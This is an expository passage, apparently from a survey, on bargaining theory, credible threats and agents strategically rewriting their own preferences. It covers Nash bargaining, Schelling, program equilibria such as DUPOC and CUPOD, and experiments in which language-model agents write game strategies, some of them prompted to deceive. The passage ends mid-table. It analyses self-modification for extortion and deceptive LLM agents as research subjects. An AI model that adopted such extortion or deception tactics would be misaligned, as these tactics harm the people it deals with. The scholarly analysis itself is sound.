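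For example, suppose two agents divide one unit of fuel and one of metal. Agent 1 cares more about fuel, and its true utility is F^¾ × M^¼, where F and M are the amounts it gets. Agent 2 cares more about metal, with the exponents reversed. In equilibrium, both claim to value a unit of fuel and a unit of metal equally. Each then declares a utility of 2 for having everything, and Nash's rule guarantees each at least half of that. Agent 2 must therefore get at least 1 unit of goods in total, which leaves at most 1 for agent 1. Given its true preferences, agent 1 would choose three-quarters fuel and one-quarter metal, and the rest is what agent 2 would choose for its own unit. Many divisions tie under the declared utilities, but Sobel's game also lets the agents propose how to break ties, so they choose this one.

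*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the result to any number of parties, to parties that start with goods of their own, and to projects that benefit everyone. When the parties declare linear utilities in equilibrium, they reach the allocations that a market would produce from their true preferences. With more than two parties, or with shared projects, Kıbrıs assumes that everyone prefers having some of every good to lacking any of them. Without this assumption, two parties deciding on a shared project can reach an equilibrium even though both would prefer another outcome.

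These results about mutual lying are reassuring, but they cover only some of the equilibria. Gómez notes that Sobel also found equilibria with non-linear declarations, and nobody had characterised the full set.

### Forcing a chosen outcome

In the models so far, the parties still admit that a deal is better than no deal. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, shows that the results are far worse if they can lie about that too. He calls an outcome admissible if both sides prefer it to disagreement, and proves that either party, if it knows the other's preferences, can force Nash's rule to pick any admissible outcome it likes. It does this by declaring every other admissible outcome worse than no deal, so that only its chosen outcome remains.

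Suppose two players must choose between A, B and C, and both get 0 if they disagree.

| | True utilities | Player 1 lies | Both players lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 2 | 10, 2 | 10, −30 |
| **B** | 7, 7 | −30, 7 | −30, −30 |
| **C** | 2, 10 | −30, 10 | −30, 10 |
| **Nash's rule picks** | B | A | No deal |

With the true utilities, the products are 20 for A, 49 for B and 20 for C, and no lottery has a higher product than B, so Nash's rule picks B. If player 1 declares that B and C are worth −30 to it, A is the only outcome that both seem to prefer to disagreement, and the rule picks A. Player 1's true payoff rises from 7 to 10, and player 2's falls from 7 to 2.

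Armstrong notes that the liar may have to exaggerate a lot, because Nash's rule can also pick lotteries. If player 1 had declared only −5 for B and C, the rule would have chosen C with a probability of about 21% and A otherwise. Player 1's true average utility would then be 8.33, which is more than 7 but less than the full 10. With the declared −30, moving a probability q from A to C changes the product of the declared utilities from 20 to 20 − 320q², so any chance of C lowers it, as does any chance of B.

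If player 2 uses the same trick to insist on C, no outcome remains that both claim to prefer to disagreement. Even a lottery between A and C fails, because player 1 appears willing to accept one only if the chance of A is above 75%, and player 2 only if it is below 25%. Both players get 0, although each would have got 7 by telling the truth.

Armstrong proves similar results for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and for a rule of his own, so choosing one of these instead of Nash's doesn't solve the problem. He had argued earlier that, under a few assumptions, a party can sometimes gain by lying about its preferences under any rule that always picks efficient deals. A strategy-proof rule, which never rewards a party for presenting false preferences, would therefore have to pick inefficient deals in some cases or violate one of those assumptions.

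Lying is riskier when the liar knows less about the other player. If A were really worth −5 to player 2, player 1's lie would make any deal impossible, even with lotteries, and player 1 would lose the 7 it could have had. Armstrong leaves open whether lying still benefits a player who doesn't know its opponent's preferences, and whether a rough estimate of those preferences is enough to limit the liar's gains.

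### How real changes differ from lies

The $80 agent used Armstrong's method, but its new preferences were real. Nash's rule gives the same split whether a utility function is real or pretended. If an agent verifiably changes from square-root to linear utility and the other side bargains with it on that basis, its share still rises from a third to a half. If both agents adopt linear utility, they still split the money evenly. Changing to a convex utility function can also backfire, as it can when the change is pretended. A verified change also gives an agent the kind of commitment that Gómez's first mover needs.

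If talks fail after players 1 and 2 have both lied about their preferences, each can admit that B was acceptable, and they can still get 7 each. If they have really changed their utility functions, each prefers no deal to B, and neither will want to change back. A changed agent is therefore more convincing than a liar, but a clash between two changed agents is harder to resolve.

A real change to an agent's utility function can also affect what it does after the deal. Suppose the agent that became linear is offered a coin toss that would turn its half of the money into either 1.1 or nothing. It accepts, because the average payout of 0.55 is more than the 0.5 it has. Under its original square-root utility, the gamble is worth about 0.52, less than the 0.58 it would have got from the certain third it could have had without changing. An agent that had only pretended to become linear would have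 declined the bet and kept its half. An agent could avoid this problem by becoming linear only about the shares in this one negotiation, or by making the change expire once both sides have signed a binding deal. Having the change expire on a fixed date would be less useful, since the other side could wait for the date to pass.

Sobel's result carries over less easily from lying about preferences to changing them. If the agents dividing fuel and metal change themselves to value the two equally, agent 1 no longer cares whether it gets mostly fuel or mostly metal. By its original preferences, getting mostly fuel is worth 0.57, an equal division 0.5, and getting mostly metal 0.33. An agent that had lied about its preferences would still push for the fuel, but one that had changed them would do so only if it had kept the original ones for breaking ties.

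Delegation is a closer comparison because a delegate really has the preferences that the other side faces. In Segendorff (1998), *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, two nations each divide their resources between a good that only they enjoy, such as health care, and one that benefits both, such as cutting emissions. A decision-maker in each nation picks a representative, who may care more or less about the shared good, and the representatives bargain by Nash's rule. If talks fail, the representatives either hand the decision back or decide for their own nation, and Segendorff compares these two cases. The table shows the outcomes when the decision-makers have identical preferences.

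| | Resources each nation gives to the shared good | Utility of each decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| **No negotiation** | 80% | 1.278 |
| **Decision-makers negotiate themselves** | 90% | 1.340 |
| **Representatives negotiate but hand back the decision if talks fail** | 86% | 1.327 |
| **Representatives negotiate and decide if talks fail** | 75% | 1.223 |

Both decision-makers pick representatives who care less about the shared good than they do. Their incentive to do this is stronger when the representatives also decide what happens if talks fail. Such a representative would contribute less to the shared good after a failure, which makes failure worse for the other nation and weakens its bargaining position. Each decision-maker gains from this if the other doesn't do the same, but when both do it, they end up worse off than if they had never negotiated.

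Representatives with this authority have more concave utility functions than the people who chose them, which is the opposite of the best lie in Crawford and Varian's model. Concavity still weakens their bargaining position, but the threat of contributing less after a breakdown outweighs this disadvantage. An agent that has rewritten itself will usually be the one acting if talks fail, so it is more like these representatives than like a liar. If its actions after a breakdown affect the other side, becoming less risk-averse may not be its best change.

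## Changing preferences to make threats and refusals credible

Segendorff's representatives did not need to bind themselves, because once negotiations had broken down, they wanted to contribute less to the shared good. It is harder for a negotiator to make a credible threat if the only harm it can threaten is one it would rather not carry out when the time comes.

### Threats, warnings and promises

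In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) uses the word "threat" only when the speaker would prefer not to carry it out. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that they will call the police is giving a warning, because they would want to call the police anyway. A homeowner who says they will shoot is making a threat, because they would probably prefer not to. The trespasser therefore has good reason to doubt the threat, but not the warning.

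A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can hold the promiser to it or release them. People give something up when their promises work or their threats fail. Schelling points out that a threat often needs a promise alongside it, because a target gains nothing by giving in if the harm follows anyway. Promises can also be hard to make believable. Schelling notes that a kidnapper may want to free a victim who would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the two may find no way to make that promise binding.

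Suppose a threatener demands 10 from a target and says it will do serious damage if the target refuses.

| | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −10 | 10 |
| **Target refuses and the threatener acts** | −100 | −20 |
| **Target refuses and the threatener does nothing** | 0 | 0 |

Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 20 if it acts and nothing if it walks away, so it walks away. The target can predict this, so it refuses and the threat fails, even though the damage would be ten times as bad for the target as paying.

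### A taste for revenge

Now suppose the threatener rewrites itself to get extra utility r from punishing a refusal, and shows the target its new code. After a refusal, carrying out the threat is worth r − 20 to it and doing nothing is worth 0, so it carries out the threat if r is more than 20. The target would then lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it pays. The threatener gains 10 by its original preferences and never has to take revenge. Omohundro's vengeful agent used the same kind of edit to deter an attack, but the edit works just as well for extortion.

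The taste for revenge can also be too strong. If r is 25, punishing a refusal is worth 5 to the changed agent, which is less than the 10 it gets from a payment. If r is 40, punishing is worth 20, so the agent prefers a refusal to a payment. It then has a reason to make demands that nobody will meet, and by its original preferences it loses 20 each time it punishes a refusal. The agent must also enjoy punishing only refusals. If it enjoyed harming the target whether or not the target paid, the target would have no reason to pay.

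Schelling does a similar calculation for a threatener who arranges to suffer a penalty for backing down. In one of his games, one player needs a penalty of at least 3 to make a threat believable, and the other needs at least 4. If the only penalty available is between 3 and 4, only the first player can make a believable threat, and the other loses because it can't arrange a large enough penalty for itself. An agent that can write any number into its utility function can make the penalty as large as it needs.

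Schelling also argues that a threat can be plausible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener at least as much as the target. If the threatener would lose 500 instead of 20 by acting, a taste for revenge worth slightly more than 500 would still make the target give in, and the threatener would never incur the loss. But this assumes that the target is certain to give in.

### When the target might refuse

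The target might misread the new code, care less about the damage than the threatener thinks, or have changed its own preferences. Let p be the chance that it gives in. By the threatener's original preferences, becoming vengeful and making the demand is better than doing nothing if

10p − 20(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be more than 2/3. If acting cost 500, the threatener would need the target to give in more than 98% of the time, so the cost of a threat matters a great deal once it might fail.

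Schelling shows that a threatener can reduce this risk by committing to act only with some probability. In one of his examples, a driver speeds up when a hitchhiker pulls a gun, risking a fatal crash until the hitchhiker throws the gun away. In the example above, a 10% chance of losing 100 is as bad for the target as paying 10, so a threat to act with a probability slightly above 10% is enough. The threatener's average loss from a refusal falls from 20 to about 2, and the threatener gains on average if the target gives in more than about one time in six.

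A simple taste for revenge can't produce a threat to punish with only some probability, because an agent that prefers to punish will do so every time. The agent would have to care about obeying a published lottery, or choose a milder punishment. Schelling's calculation assumes that the chance of a threat failing doesn't depend on its size. If some targets fear the damage less than others, a smaller threat will fail more often.

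### A dislike of conceding

The target can also rewrite itself to add a disutility k to giving in. Paying is then worth −10 − k, compared with −100 for refusing and suffering the damage, so if k is more than 90, the target will refuse even when it is sure the threatener will carry out the threat. If the threatener sees this before changing its own preferences, it has no reason to become vengeful, since that would lower its payoff from 0 to −20. Both sides get 0, and the target keeps the 10 it would have paid.

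Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could protect itself from blackmail by changing its preferences, but point out that blackmail is hard to define. A barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment is also demanding money, so an agent that hated every kind of concession couldn't buy anything. The agent might also want to be able to bribe some of its enemies to join its side.

A fixed dislike of conceding also protects the target only up to a point. With k at 95, the target refuses when the damage is 100, but pays when it is 1,000. Miller and colleagues discuss an extreme version called Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands a small payment and threatens an astronomically large harm. Even if the agent thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real, the expected harm can be larger than the payment. They suggest that an agent might change its utility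 function to make itself immune to such threats, which would take more than adding a fixed number. (An agent could instead adopt a surrogate goal, which gives threateners something less important to aim at.)

The target may not need new preferences if it can act before anyone threatens it. Schelling gives the example of police officers whose traffic tickets are numbered and impossible to erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer give in to a threat.

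### Who changes first

The table shows what happens for each combination of changes, with the target's payoff first. All the payoffs use the agents' original preferences.

| | Threatener keeps its preferences | Threatener becomes vengeful |
|---|---|---|
| **Target keeps its preferences** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Target comes to hate conceding** | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |

If the target changes first and the threatener sees it, the threatener does best by not changing, and both get 0. If the threatener changes first and the target sees it, the target does best by not changing and paying. The same two agents can therefore reach either outcome, depending on whose change the other sees first.

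As with any strategic self-modification, the target gains nothing from a change that the other side doesn't see in time. If the threatener is already vengeful, a target that makes itself hate conceding ends up 90 worse off than one that doesn't. Schelling makes the same point about stubbornness and disbelief, which help a target only if it shows them before the threatener commits.

If both sides change without seeing the other's change, they get the worst outcome in the table. Parfit (2001) describes such a case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One always carries out threats and uses a bomb to make the other a slave. The slave then becomes someone who always ignores threats, which should bring freedom. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The slave ignores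 the threat, and the bomber carries it out.

Schelling notes that after a threat has failed, both sides usually want to find a way out of it, though they may disagree about how. A threatener that staked its reputation might accept a face-saving excuse, but an agent with a real taste for revenge would not, because it now wants to carry out the threat.

### Reputation, delegates and anger

A threatener can sometimes get the same result without changing its preferences. If it expects to meet many targets, it may carry out a failed threat to show the others that it follows through. In the example, the threatener loses 20 by acting, so it gains overall if this leads at least three later targets to hand over 10 each. Schelling adds that a threatener can build credibility by splitting a large threat into small ones. A country may not believe an aid donor's threat to cut off all aid, but the donor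 can cut aid slightly each time the country misuses funds.

Reputation is less useful in a single encounter, and the ability to self-modify may weaken it further. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that has ruined its reputation for honesty could rewrite itself to be trustworthy and start again. Others know this, so they have less reason to think the agent will keep its word to protect its reputation. They may also become suspicious of an agent that could make itself honest but chooses not to.

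A threatener can also hand the decision to a delegate who would want to carry out the threat. Schelling's examples include giving sadists the power to punish, and letting an insurance company handle a claim because it has to sue to protect its reputation. The threatener must make sure it can't call the delegate off. A contract with a third party that penalizes backing down by more than 20 would also work, though the target might pay the third party to cancel it, as with the house buyer's bet.

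People already have something like a taste for revenge. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, studies which tastes people would have if those tastes developed to help them commit to actions that later look unattractive. He gives the example of blushing, which embarrasses people when it exposes a lie but is valuable when they need others to trust them.

In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) model how anger can make a threat believable. Player 1 can share $20, keeping $7 and giving $13 to player 2, or try to grab $17 and leave player 2 with $3. If player 1 grabs, player 2 can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A player 2 who cares only about money will accept the $3.

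In the model, player 2 gets angry if the best payoff still available is less than they expected. If they expected $13, the shortfall is $10, and accepting is worth

3 − θ × 10 × 17

where θ measures how strongly they want to take out their frustration on player 1. Punishing is worth 0, so player 2 punishes if θ is more than 3/170, or about 0.018. If player 2 expected player 1 to grab, there is no shortfall and no anger, and they accept the $3. A threat can therefore make itself credible. If player 2 thinks that player 1 believes the threat, player 2 expects to get $13 and will be angry enough to punish if it doesn't happen. In the experiment that Dufwenberg and colleagues ran, threats changed what people expected, made costly punishment more common and deterred other players from grabbing.

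Visible anger can also make a threat more credible. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports an experiment in which people decided how much money to offer someone who could reject the offer. When the other person demanded 70% of the money, people offered more after seeing a film clip of an angry face than after seeing a neutral one. The expression made no difference when the demand was an even split, which was believable anyway. An agent that can show its code can prove more directly what it will do, and its taste for revenge doesn't have to depend on what it expected.

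### Keeping to a plan without new preferences

The philosopher David Gauthier argues that a rational agent can sometimes follow through on a commitment that leaves it worse off, without changing its preferences. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts an example from David Hume in which two farmers would both do better if they helped each other with the harvest. One farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, so the neighbour would have to help first. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the favour. If that farmer chooses each action by its consequences from then on, the neighbour will get no help in return. The neighbour foresees this, and both harvest alone.

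Gauthier answers that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. The farmer is a poor liar, so they can get help only by giving a sincere assurance, which they can't do while planning to break it. Their best available course is to give the assurance and keep it. This gives them a reason to help harvest the neighbour's crops, even though they still don't care about those crops.

This argument works better for assurances than for threats. A farmer who returns the favour is still better off than if they had harvested alone, but a threatener who carries out the threat after a refusal gets −20, and could have had 0 by never making it. Although Gauthier had earlier defended retaliation in nuclear deterrence, his 1994 theory supports keeping assurances but not carrying out failed threats.

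Parfit argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He uses the coconut case against Gauthier's earlier claim that it is rational to act on any disposition one had good reason to acquire. That claim implies that the former slave should refuse to hand over the coconut and die. Gauthier replied that people need not stick to a disposition once they know it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats had once saved the former slave's life. In that case the disposition has made their life go better overall, so even Gauthier's revised view implies that they should refuse and die.

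Gauthier's reply also creates a problem for an agent whose code others can read. If the agent will ignore threats only until someone makes a serious one, a threatener can see this and make a serious one. The agent can avoid this problem by rewriting its utility function, because with k above 90 it prefers to refuse. Parfit could still object that the agent is giving up 90 by its original preferences, but the agent no longer judges by them.

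### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory offers another way to refuse threats without changing preferences. An agent that follows it acts on the policy (a full plan for every situation it might face) that would have had the best results on average, judged from before it knew which situation it was in. It sticks to that policy after receiving a threat, even if a different action would then leave it better off. Miller and colleagues say that the choice of decision theory probably matters for cases like blackmail, but they don't pursue the question.

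Suppose the threatener reads the target's code before deciding whether to become vengeful. If the target's policy is to pay, the threatener changes itself and the target loses 10. If its policy is to refuse, the threatener leaves it alone and the target loses nothing. An updateless target therefore refuses, though it still thinks that losing 10 is better than losing 100. (Because the threatener needs a better than 2/3 chance of payment, it would be enough for the target to refuse slightly more than one time in three.)

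Such a target can also be more selective than one that hates conceding. If a flood will do 100 worth of damage unless the target spends 10 on a barrier, the target builds the barrier, because its policy has no effect on whether the flood comes. It can respond sensibly to a warning in Schelling's sense, where the other side would do the damage anyway for its own reasons and refusing to pay won't prevent it. The target refuses only when its refusal would have removed the other side's reason for making the threat.

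But the threatener can reason in the same way. If it expects targets to read its policy and give in, it can choose to punish every refusal without coming to want revenge. Updateless decision theory doesn't determine which side should adapt to the other, so the outcome depends on whose policy responds to whose, rather than on who changes first.

Refusing also can't deter a threatener that committed itself without considering the target's policy. Suppose a fraction c of threateners have made themselves vengeful regardless of that policy, and the rest read the target's code before deciding whether to commit. If the target always pays, it loses 10 each time. If it always refuses, it loses 100 to each threatener in the first group and nothing to the others, an average of 100c, so refusing is better only if c is less than 10%.

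A defender of refusal can reply that c itself depends on what targets do. Committing blindly is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of targets give in, so if most targets refuse, few threateners will choose to commit blindly. This reply works when threateners choose their preferences strategically, but not when they are vengeful because of evolution or a designer's mistake. The target could try giving in only to threateners that committed before reading its code, but then every threatener would have a reason to do so.

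## How programs can respond to an opponent that has changed itself

When agents change themselves one after the other, the first to commit has the advantage. In a program game, neither side goes first, and an agent that has made itself tougher faces a program that can read the change and respond to it. The change pays if the other program backs down, and fails if it holds firm. (This assumes that the code each side shows is the code that runs.)

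### Which deals programs can sustain

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result showing that a game has a very wide range of equilibria. The best-known folk theorems are about repeated games, in which players can punish each other in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but programs can still punish each other in it because each reads the other's code before acting.

The range of equilibria depends on how harshly each player can punish the other. A player's min–max payoff is the lowest payoff its opponent can limit it to when the player responds as well as it can. In the demand game, the harshest punishment is to demand High. The punished player can still get 40 by demanding Low, so each player's min–max payoff is 40. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least its min–max payoff.

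Tennenholtz proved that the program equilibria of a two-player game can produce every individually rational pair of payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently. To sustain one of these pairs, both players submit the same program, which plays the agreed strategy against a copy of itself and punishes any other program. A player that submits a different program gets at most its min–max payoff, so it can't gain by switching.

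In the demand game, this covers every division of the money from 60–40 to 40–60. For example, the players get a 53–47 split if Column always demands Low and Row demands High 30% of the time. It also covers wasteful outcomes. If both players demand High 40% of the time, they clash in 16% of games and average 42 each, which is still above 40.

Independent randomising works less well in some other games. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two players can each fight for a prize worth 10 or give it up. If only one fights, that player gets the whole prize. If both fight, each gets 2, and if neither does, both get nothing. Each would average 5 if a shared coin toss decided who fights, but the best equal outcome is about 3.1 each if they randomise independently.

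Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any finite two-player game with known payoffs. They construct a single set of commitment devices whose equilibria cover every individually rational outcome, including those that need a shared coin toss. Each device specifies a deal, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same deal, they add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as their random draw. A player that picks its number at random makes the draw fair whatever the other player picks, so they don't need a trusted third party. If the deals differ, each device plays its fallback action, which is chosen to hold the other player to the min–max payoff. Either player can also decline to commit and play the original game as usual.

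With so many equilibria, the players have to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think non-binding talk beforehand would probably be enough for the players to coordinate. That seems likely when the parties only need to choose the same contract, but less so when one wants 60–40 and the other 50–50.

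### Punishing a changed opponent or giving in to it

Suppose both sides in the demand game submit the program "Low against a copy of myself, High against anything else". The texts match, so both demand Low and each gets 50. If one agent instead rewrites itself to always demand High, the texts differ, so the other program also demands High and both get nothing. The rewritten agent could have got 40 by demanding Low, but that is less than 50. Neither side gains by changing alone, so the equal split is stable.

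Suppose one side submits a program that predicts what the other will do and makes the best reply. Against "Always High", it demands Low, and the split is 60–40. This is also an equilibrium, because the agent that always demands High gets the most the game offers, and no program could get more than 40 against it. Always making the best reply rewards opponents for becoming tougher. It also penalises them for becoming softer, because the best reply to "Always Low" is High.

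Transparency therefore allows programs to punish self-modification or give in to it, and doesn't determine which they will do. But a stable equal split needs programs that can detect a switch to High. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that see only part of each other. They prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes, pure program equilibria can produce only the original game's pure equilibria. In the demand game, these are 60–40 and 40–60. Duclaux and colleagues also show that such equilibria survive however much or little the programs can see, so the lopsided splits are possible with or without transparency.

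A program that punishes by answering High with High also hurts itself, because it gets 0 when it could have had 40 by giving in. This loss never occurs if the threat of punishment keeps everyone at 50–50, but some opponents may have made themselves tough without considering how others would respond. Suppose a fraction c of opponents always demand High, and the rest choose their program to suit the one they face. The copy-checking program gets 50 from the adaptable opponents and 0 from the stubborn ones, an average of 50(1 − c). The best-replying program gets 40 from everyone, because the adaptable opponents also choose "Always High" against it. Punishing therefore gives the higher average only if c is below 20%.

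A milder punishment would hold up better. If a program answers "Always High" with High only one time in six, the tough opponent averages 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it gains nothing by being tough. The punishing program averages about 33 in these encounters instead of 0, and it does better than the best-replying program as long as c is below 60%. It would have to punish slightly more often than one time in six to make toughness strictly worse. (Programs could also renegotiate after a clash, an option that comes up again with safe Pareto improvements.)

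### Reading for behaviour instead of matching text

The copy-checking program punishes even harmless edits to an opponent's code. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle".

Critch and colleagues instead study programs that try to prove how the other program will behave. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their programs never refer to the payoffs, so the results carry over to the demand game if Low stands for cooperating and High for defecting. One program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every proof of up to k characters and demands Low if it finds one showing that the other program will demand Low against it. Otherwise, it demands High. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never demands Low against an opponent that demands High.

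It is hard to predict what two copies of DUPOC would do, because each demands Low only if it first proves that the other will, and what the other does depends on what it can prove about the first. This seems to require an endless chain of reasoning that could not fit in a finite proof. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

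Both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if one can prove that a short proof of a statement would make the statement true, then the statement has a proof. Here the statement is that both copies demand Low. A short enough proof of it would make it true, because each copy would find the proof and demand Low. The theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists, and the copies find it. The proof avoids the regress by using a self-referential sentence, roughly "if the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate".

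The same reasoning shows that two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") both demand High and get nothing. CUPOD demands Low unless it can prove that the other program will demand High. A short proof that both copies demand High would cause them to do so, making its own conclusion true, so they find such a proof. CUPOD does this even though its default of demanding Low makes it seem the friendlier design. The table compares the programs in the demand game when k is large, with the payoff of the program named on the left first.

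| | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against "Always High" | Against "Always Low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-checking program** | 50, 50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **DUPOC** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| **CUPOD** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues have settled this for a specific proof system and checked the result in the proof-checking language Lean. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC turns it into CUPOD, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the demand game, DUPOC gets 60 and CUPOD gets 40. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal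 their inner workings to move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones.

Two copies of DUPOC make the equal split stable, just as two copy-checking programs do. DUPOC checks only what its opponent will do, not the opponent's utility function or how its code was written. It therefore doesn't punish an agent for editing its utility function, provided the agent still demands Low in a way that DUPOC can verify. If the agent's code becomes too complicated to analyse, DUPOC demands High even if the agent would have demanded Low, so an agent that changes itself has a reason to keep its code readable.

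Finding the proofs is the practical difficulty. Trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the search can start anywhere, and two DUPOCs that try the known proof first would cooperate within a fraction of a second. That helps with familiar opponents, but Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to formally verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary.

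Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. Cooper and colleagues note that simulation-based programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same way. But if each program always simulated the other, they would never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having a program occasionally cooperate without running a simulation, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

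These methods help a program work out what its opponent will do, but the program's author still has to decide how it should respond. A program that can prove its opponent will demand High could still respond by demanding Low, which would again reward the opponent for being tough.

### Whether new preferences add anything to a program

It isn't obvious why an agent in a program game would need to change its preferences. It could submit the same program with its original preferences as it would with new ones. The opponent would read the same code and respond in the same way, so the outcome would be the same by the agent's original preferences. Changing preferences therefore adds nothing if the program covers every situation that can arise.

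Real programs may leave some decisions open. Kalai and colleagues mention commitment devices that only rule out some of a player's options and let the player choose among the rest later. That later choice depends on the player's preferences at the time. An agent may also submit a program that contains a utility function and a procedure for maximising it, because nobody can list every situation in advance. The agent can then choose a program by rewriting its preferences.

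For example, suppose the agent that changed its utility for yielding to a High demand from 40 to −10 faces an opponent committed to High. At the last moment, the agent learns that a clash would also destroy equipment worth 200 to it. A program that always demands High would lose 200. The changed agent prefers −10 to −200, so it yields and gets 40 by its original preferences. If the equipment were worth only 5, the changed agent would choose the clash and lose 5, when yielding would have given it 40 by its original preferences. New preferences let the agent adapt to surprises, but not always in the way its original preferences would favour.

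An agent's changed self is rather like another agent that it has to predict. The forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that cooperating with another agent and modifying oneself are difficult for the same reason. In both cases, an agent must ensure that a mind as complex as its own will act in its interests, even though it can't fully analyse that mind. The post concludes that an agent might as well judge a proposed self-modification with the same code it uses to play games against others.

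Preferences also matter when the other side doesn't know them. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players who make conditional commitments after learning private information, such as how much they value a deal. These players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone, but only if nobody would gain by pretending to have different information. This condition can rule out efficient deals. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that players can sometimes recover those deals if they can also make what they reveal depend on the other side's commitments. In its examples, the ability to reveal information unconditionally isn't enough. For instance, an agent might reveal the lowest offer it would accept only to a program that won't use this against it.

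### Preferences that respond to the opponent's preferences

An agent can build the conditional response into its preferences instead of its program. In *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, Herold and Kuzmics (2009) study how preferences evolve in symmetric two-player games when players can see each other's preferences perfectly or almost perfectly. They allow a player's preferences over outcomes to depend on the opponent's preferences. Preferences are discriminating if they lead a player to treat different types of opponent differently in the same situation, and evolutionarily stable if a population that has them can resist small numbers of newcomers with different ones. They find that in most games, only discriminating preferences can be evolutionarily stable.

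The demand game shows why. Suppose everyone in a population cares only about money, and they all randomise as in the third equilibrium, averaging 48. A newcomer that visibly hates yielding gets 60 from each of them, so its type spreads. Now suppose everyone instead prefers to demand Low from their own type and High from any other type. They get 50 from each other. A newcomer that hates yielding clashes with almost everyone it meets and gets nothing, and one that cares only about money yields and gets 40, so neither type spreads.

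Such preferences work much like the copy-checking program and share its main weakness, since players who have them also punish harmless differences. They don't determine which outcome the players reach, either. Herold and Kuzmics show that strongly stable discriminating preferences can sustain any symmetric outcome that gives players more than their min–max payoff. These outcomes include the equal split and the wasteful outcome in which everyone demands High 40% of the time and gets an average payoff of 42.

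The result qualifies the earlier finding that a small distortion of preferences almost always helps, because that theorem assumed an opponent with ordinary preferences. Against an opponent whose preferences depend on whom it faces, even a small visible change can hurt the player who makes it. But evolution can keep punishers in a population because they do well on average, whereas an agent choosing its own preferences may already know that it faces a stubborn opponent, and would then do better to yield.

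### Experiments with language models

Before language models, programs had trouble using each other's code. Glass describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind could read each other's source. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Language models are much better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested twelve models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that acted randomly were harder to predict. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

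In a further experiment, pairs of agents running the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs over matches of ten stages. At each stage, both agents submitted programs that played each other for ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. From the second stage on, each agent could see its opponent's previous program and revise its own. The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing.

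The programs made most use of the opponent's code at the first stage, and later relied more on the history of play. The agents still adapted to each other between stages, and only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. Prompts told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where this would help. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of evolution based on the payoffs, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents.

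This is fairly close to a test of changing preferences. Someone who cares only about points could use the results to choose their agent's objective. In the Coin Game, they would choose the undistorted objective, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best choice depended on the opponent. But the opponents saw only the agent's code, not its objective, and no agent could choose or change its own objective.

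Glass replaced programs with short strategy documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Utility grows with the logarithm of a player's units, so the recipient gains about five times as much utility from a split as the dictator loses. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The table shows the top three and the bottom two.

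| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
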